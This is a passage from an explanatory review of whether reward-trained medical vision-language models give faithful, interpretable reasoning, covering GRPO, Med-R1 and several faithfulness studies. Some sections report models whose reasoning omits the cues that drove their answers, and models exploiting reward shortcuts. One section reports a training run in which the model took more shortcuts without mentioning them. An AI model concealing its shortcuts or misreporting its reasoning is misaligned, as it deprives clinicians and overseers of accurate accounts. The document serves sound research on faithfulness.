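Unlike their supervised networks, Stember and Shalu's agents learned from rewards, and the tumour-finding agents also worked in steps. A fair comparison would need three systems to separate the effects of these two differences.

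| System | What it learns from | Output |
|---|---|---|
| RL agent | Rewards for each move | A path and a final position |
| Supervised network that moves in steps | The correct move at each position | A path and a final position |
| Supervised network with a single output | The tumour's coordinates | A final position |

All three systems would train on the same scans and have the same number of weights, apart from the output layer. The researchers would score each system's final position by the same rule, such as whether the point lies inside the tumour, and continue only if the systems were about equally accurate. They would also need to train several copies of each from different random starting weights, to avoid mistaking a quirk of one network for an effect of the training method.

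The researchers would then train a second version of each system on scans with a planted shortcut, such as a small bright mark in the corner nearest the tumour. Because they had planted the shortcut, they would know what a good explanation should show.

The first part of the experiment would test the systems themselves by editing new scans:

1. Remove the tumour and fill the gap with realistic healthy tissue.
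2. Move the tumour to another part of the brain and leave the mark where it was.
3. Move the mark and leave the tumour where it was.
4. Make an edit of the same size in healthy tissue, to check that the systems are not simply reacting to signs of editing.

The agent and the supervised network that moves in steps would search each edited scan again from the same starting point. A system that recognises tumours should follow the tumour and ignore the mark. The researchers could also check whether each heatmap was brightest over the feature whose removal changed the output most, and compare the heatmap with a random one and with the average tumour outline.

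The second part would test the explanations on radiologists. Each would see the same number of example outputs from one system, and half would be assigned a system that uses a shortcut. Some would see only the examples, some would also get the system's reward table or a description of its labels and loss, and others would also get heatmaps or, for the two systems that move in steps, action traces. The radiologists would then mark where they expected the system to finish on new scans, including some edited ones, and say whether they thought it was using a shortcut.

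If the reward table helped radiologists predict the agent more than the description of labels and loss helped them predict the supervised networks, the result would be direct evidence for Stember and Shalu's claim. If the action traces helped equally with both systems that move in steps, the benefit would come from the steps and not from the rewards.

Such a study would not have to be very large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 60% to 75%, it would need about 150 independent predictions per group. Ten radiologists marking 30 scans each would supply 300, which leaves some allowance because predictions by the same person are not independent.

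## Image-reading language models trained with rewards

The argument for RL returned in a new form in 2025 and 2026, when researchers began using rewards to train vision-language models (VLMs) to write out their reasoning before answering a medical question. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) criticize supervised training much as Stember and Shalu did, saying that it encourages shortcuts and often produces predictions without traceable reasoning. They present RL as a way to make medical models more interpretable and better at unfamiliar tasks. Their model's explanation is a paragraph of ordinary English, which a doctor can read without knowing about rewards or Q-values.

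### How GRPO turns scores into training

Many of these models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. In Med-R1, one round of training works like this:

1. The model receives an image and a multiple-choice question and writes four complete responses. It picks words partly at random, so the responses differ.
2. A program scores each response. It gives one point for the right format, with the reasoning and the answer each between the required markers, and one point for the correct letter.
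3. The program converts each score into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the response is than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the response's score, r̄ is the average score of the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Suppose the correct answer is C and the four responses are as follows:

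| Response | Format | Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked reasoning, then C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Marked reasoning, then A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No marked reasoning, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No marked reasoning, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The average score is 1. The squared distances from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so σ is √0.5, or 0.71. The best response is one point above the average, so its advantage is 1/0.71, or 1.41. Some versions of GRPO calculate σ slightly differently. The formula in *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) would give the best and worst responses advantages of 1.22 and −1.22.

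The training program then maximizes

J = average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

- ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write response i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it.
- "clip" keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
- D measures how far the model has moved from the one training started with, and β sets the penalty for moving.

If ε is 0.2, making the first response 20% more likely raises its contribution from 1.41 to 1.70. Any increase beyond 20% adds nothing more, so a single lucky response can't change the model too much at once.

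This calculation doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. The ratio ρᵢ covers the whole response, so a correct letter makes the entire paragraph before it more likely, including any false statements. Two responses that describe different organs earn the same score if both have the right format and give C as the answer. The program also doesn't check whether the model used its reasoning to choose the letter.

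One of Med-R1's published examples shows how little the reward requires. The model had to name the abnormality on an abdominal CT scan from four options: pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis (urinary stones) and osteoporosis. It wrote that the abnormality was "not immediately clear", then that a "large, dense mass" in the lower right abdomen could suggest urolithiasis. This was correct, so the response would earn both points. But a large mass is an odd description of a urinary stone, and anyone who recognised an abdomen could have ruled out pneumonia and sinusitis without finding the stone.

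### Med-R1 with and without reasoning

Lai and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose model with about 2 billion weights. They used 88,996 questions about eight kinds of medical image: CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, magnified skin images, photographs of the back of the eye, cross-sections of the retina, and microscope images. They trained a separate copy of the model on each kind and tested every copy on all eight. They did the same with five types of question, such as identifying anatomy and diagnosing disease.

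| Version | Average accuracy, kinds of image | Average accuracy, types of question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.1% | 42.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 63.4% |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 72.5% | 75.2% |

Lai and colleagues describe the model's explanations as accurate and clinically plausible. They give examples but report no test of whether the explanations match the images or help doctors predict the model's answers. Their numbers, like those in Stember and Shalu's studies, measure how often the system was right.

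The last row of the table raises a problem for the claim of interpretability. The researchers trained this version by asking only for a letter and giving no points to a response that contained anything else. The averages include results on the kind of image each copy had trained on. Excluding those results, the published figures average 66.1% with written reasoning and 68.8% without. Of the 56 ways to train on one kind of image and test on another, the version without reasoning did better in 42 and worse in 13. On unfamiliar types of question, both versions averaged 69.5%.

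The model could answer at least as well without the written reasoning, so that reasoning doesn't explain RL's large lead over supervised training, and a reader can't assume it contains the reasons for the answer. Lai and colleagues suspect that a model with no good medical reasoning to learn from relies on patterns from its general training, which can produce false statements about unfamiliar images. The responses also became shorter during training.

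Supervised models can write out their reasoning too. For *S-Chain* (2025), Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues had three doctors annotate about 12,000 brain MRI images from people with and without dementia. A supervised model trained on these images learns to give the coordinates of a box around the relevant area, describe what is there, grade its severity and then name the diagnosis. The annotation took about 2,100 hours of expert work, whereas Med-R1 learned without any examples of medical reasoning, which is a practical argument for RL. Le-Duc and colleagues also found important discrepancies between the supervised models' written steps and the visual evidence they referred to, so this reasoning was not fully reliable either.

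### Rewards for marked regions

A reward can also depend on where the model locates something in an image. *MedLoc-R1* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM to write its reasoning and then give the coordinates of a box around a target such as a skin lesion. It scored the box by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's box and the correct box divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and the model's is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

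The reward is 1 if the IoU reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Early in training, all eight boxes in a group may miss a strict threshold. Every reward and every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from that image. Yang and colleagues therefore started with a threshold of 0.3 and raised it in stages to 0.45, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The program moved to the next stage only when recent boxes were succeeding often and consistently and their average IoU was at least 0.1 above the current threshold. The box in the example would earn the reward in the first three stages but not in the last two.

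This reward checks a claim about the image, unlike Med-R1's. A model can't earn it reliably by choosing the most likely letter, and a radiologist can see at a glance whether the box is in the right place. The reward still doesn't depend on whether the reasoning before the box is true. If a model also gave a diagnosis, a correct box wouldn't show that the diagnosis depended on the pixels inside it, just as zooming into a region doesn't show that the model used it. The reward requires experts to mark the correct regions in advance, and a supervised model can learn from the same boxes, as S-Chain's models do.

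### Does the answer depend on the image?

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether RL made medical models rely more on the images. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one that other researchers had trained with RL on medical questions without images, and one trained with RL on questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions, once with the real image, once with a plain grey one and once with an altered one. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, later added a test with no image.

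| | Original | RL on text | RL on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Correct with a grey image | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Correct with no image | 34.5% | 47.0% | 54.8% |
| Changed its answer when the image was altered | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Described something in the image | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Kept its answer after such a description, despite the altered image | 54.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |

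The version trained on images was slightly more accurate than the original, but its answers depended less on the image. Removing the image lowered its accuracy by only four percentage points. Even when it had described a visual finding, its answer usually stayed the same when the image was altered.

The original model may have declined to answer more often when it had no image, which would make it seem to rely on images more than it did. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a model ignored the image, because "yes" may be the right answer to "Is the liver normal?" for many different scans. The first paper's statement that 60.2% of answers ignore the image entirely is therefore too strong. The two papers report matching results, but the first describes the altered images as other images from the same collection, while the second describes them as the original images with small patches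 shuffled. These problems affect all three versions, so they don't easily explain why RL on images lowered the rate of changed answers from 48.2% to 39.8%.

In the second paper, Zafar and colleagues tried to correct the problem with a new reward. Their model, CORAL, earned 1 for a correct answer and another 0.5 if its answer changed when a program swapped in a similar image with a different label. CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 percentage points higher than the original model's (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5), although some of its training questions came from the same collections as the test. The share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with the altered one fell from 14% to 6%. But contrary to the reward's purpose, CORAL kept the same answer with the altered image more often than the original model did (69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8%).

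A careful reader could have found weaknesses in this reward beforehand. It gives 0.5 for changing one wrong answer to another. The "different label" also seems to come from the question that originally accompanied the second image, so the correct answer to the current question might not change. Some pairs of images had the maximum similarity score, 1.00, and may have been the same picture attached to two questions.

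### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

One direct test is to edit a model's reasoning and see what happens to its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this with two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using 1,000 radiology questions for each. The model first wrote its reasoning and answered. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, for instance from an enlarged heart to a normal one, and worked out which answer the edited text implied. The researchers put the edited text in place of the model's own reasoning and had the model continue from there to an answer. The main results come from questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, where the edit should have changed the answer.

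LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of these cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing a clinical fact altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. The written reasoning can therefore strongly affect the answer, which is better evidence of faithfulness than any example of reasoning that looks sensible.

The effect varied with the detail that changed:

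| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med followed | MedGemma followed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Density | 47.1% | 38.5% |
| Left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Some of these groups are small, with only 29 left-right edits for LLaVA-Med and 17 density edits. Still, a mistake about the side of the body can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side, and a doctor can't assume that the answer depends on the side named in the reasoning.

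The placement of the text also mattered. When the researchers presented the same edits as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed 33.3% of them and MedGemma 55.9%. When they labelled the text as LLaVA-Med's "own earlier finding", the model followed 16.0%. A study's conclusion about LLaVA-Med could therefore depend heavily on which of these methods it used.

Even the highest figures show only that the text affects the answer, not that the text came from the image. A model might guess a diagnosis from the wording of the question, write a description to match and then follow it. Replacing the image with a grey one made LLaVA-Med 2.4 percentage points more likely to follow edits presented as evidence, and MedGemma 12.4 points more likely.

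Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared written reasoning with direct answers in seven general and medical models on five collections of medical questions. Written reasoning lowered the average accuracy of every model, from 58.4% to 57.0% for the least affected and from 76.4% to 62.1% for the most affected. It raised accuracy in only one of the 35 combinations of model and collection, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The prompts for written reasoning and direct answers also asked for different answer formats, which may account for part of the difference.

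Wu and colleagues think the models describe medical images badly and then reason from those mistakes. When they supplied the location of the relevant area and an expert-level description, one model's accuracy with written reasoning rose from 66.2% to 84.5%, about the same as when it answered directly with the same help. Blurring or removing the image also reduced accuracy more when the two models tested wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. These results suggest that written reasoning can make an answer depend more on the image while also making it less accurate.

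### What the reasoning leaves out

A model's reasoning can also mislead by omitting something that influenced its answer. According to Bhowal and colleagues, Moll and colleagues tested this by adding a false radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a drawn box to chest X-ray cases and checking whether the model's explanation mentioned the addition. Four radiologists helped validate the scoring. Text cues shifted the explanations more than image cues did, and accurate models did not necessarily give good explanations.

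*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) studied misleading cues in simpler, non-medical pictures. In the main test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a shape, and marks on the image suggested a wrong answer. On 50 pictures that the model had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the suggested answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a written hint suggesting the same wrong answer, the model chose that answer 49 times, but only six responses mentioned neither cue.

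The model's reasoning mentioned using a cue more often, but its answers were also wrong more often, so the rate of mentions alone would wrongly suggest that the model had improved. Most of the mentions were also incomplete. In 35 of the 49 wrong answers, the reasoning mentioned the written hint but not the marks. In a hospital, a model's reasoning might similarly mention a doctor's suspicion of pneumonia from the referral note but not the text marker on the X-ray that also influenced its answer.

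When the researchers told the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, wrong answers that didn't mention a cue fell from six to zero out of 40, but the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39.

### Did RL make the reasoning more faithful?

Most of these tests can't be used to determine whether RL makes models easier to interpret than supervised training does. Zafar and colleagues compared RL-trained versions of a model with the original, but not with a version that had supervised training on the same medical questions. Bhowal and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested models that other developers had already trained, and did not separate the effects of RL from those of supervised training.

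The closest evidence comes from studies of general images. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) compared GRPO with supervised training and found that the GRPO model's reasoning directed more attention to the image. The researchers thought the supervised model tended to reproduce memorized patterns of reasoning. But the GRPO model's reasoning often did not lead to its answer. Attention is also weak evidence of what determined an answer, for much the same reasons as a heatmap. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found that models trained with GRPO scored 3.1 percentage points higher than supervised ones on questions about images. Better vision should help a model describe a scan correctly, but the study did not test whether the models' descriptions affected their answers.

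Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tracked models during GRPO training on about 47,000 questions about counting and the positions of objects. They used a separate language model to check whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. As training continued, accuracy rose, but the reasoning and the answer generally matched less often. In one published example from another RL-trained model, the reasoning supported one option, but the final answer was the opposite option, which was correct.

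Zhao and colleagues point out that a match is a much weaker test than faithfulness, because reasoning can agree with an answer without having produced it. A growing mismatch is therefore a bad sign, but it may not be inevitable with RL. The commercial models they tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were considerably more consistent than the open ones. Results also varied a great deal between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

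Current evidence gives no reason to expect that rewarding a model only for its final answer makes its reasoning more faithful, and doing so may make the reasoning less faithful. It is still unknown whether supervised training would do better on medical images.

### Rewarding the reasoning itself

The obvious remedy is to include the reasoning in the reward. The design in *SafeMed-R1* uses a separate model, trained for instance on human preferences, to score how coherent and clinically sound the reasoning is. This reward can discourage nonsense, but it favours whatever reasoning the model scores highly, and a high score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. The reward also becomes harder to interpret, because a doctor who wants to know what earns a high score now has to understand another neural network.

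Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model only if its answer was correct and its reasoning agreed with the answer, which kept the two consistent. But when they also trained it on questions with a mixture of correct and misleading hints, it learned to rely on the correct hints, which were an easy way to earn full reward, and didn't learn to tell them from the misleading ones.

Penalties can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

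### Statements that a clinician can check

Written reasoning still gives clinicians specific statements to check against the image, even where it does not faithfully record how the model reached its answer. If a model reports a dense mass in the lower right abdomen, a radiologist can look there and, if there is no mass, know that at least part of the output is wrong before acting on it. A model that outputs only the letter C gives the radiologist no finding to check. A box around the supposed mass would make the check quicker.

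Bhowal and colleagues' results suggest that a radiologist could also correct a false statement in a model's reasoning and have the model continue from the corrected text. Because the answers usually followed the edited reasoning, the correction would often change the answer, though less reliably if the mistake concerned the side of the body.

Even when a statement in the model's reasoning is true, it may have had no effect on the answer, and clinicians can't check a cue that the reasoning leaves out. Fluent reasoning might also make a wrong answer more convincing. Heatmaps did little to help clinicians catch biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' trial. Written reasoning needs a similar trial, in which some clinicians see only the model's answers and others also see its reasoning.

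The reply is also an argument for written reasoning rather than for RL. S-Chain's supervised models produce statements and boxes that a doctor can check in the same way, and Wu and colleagues got written reasoning from all seven of their models just by asking for it.
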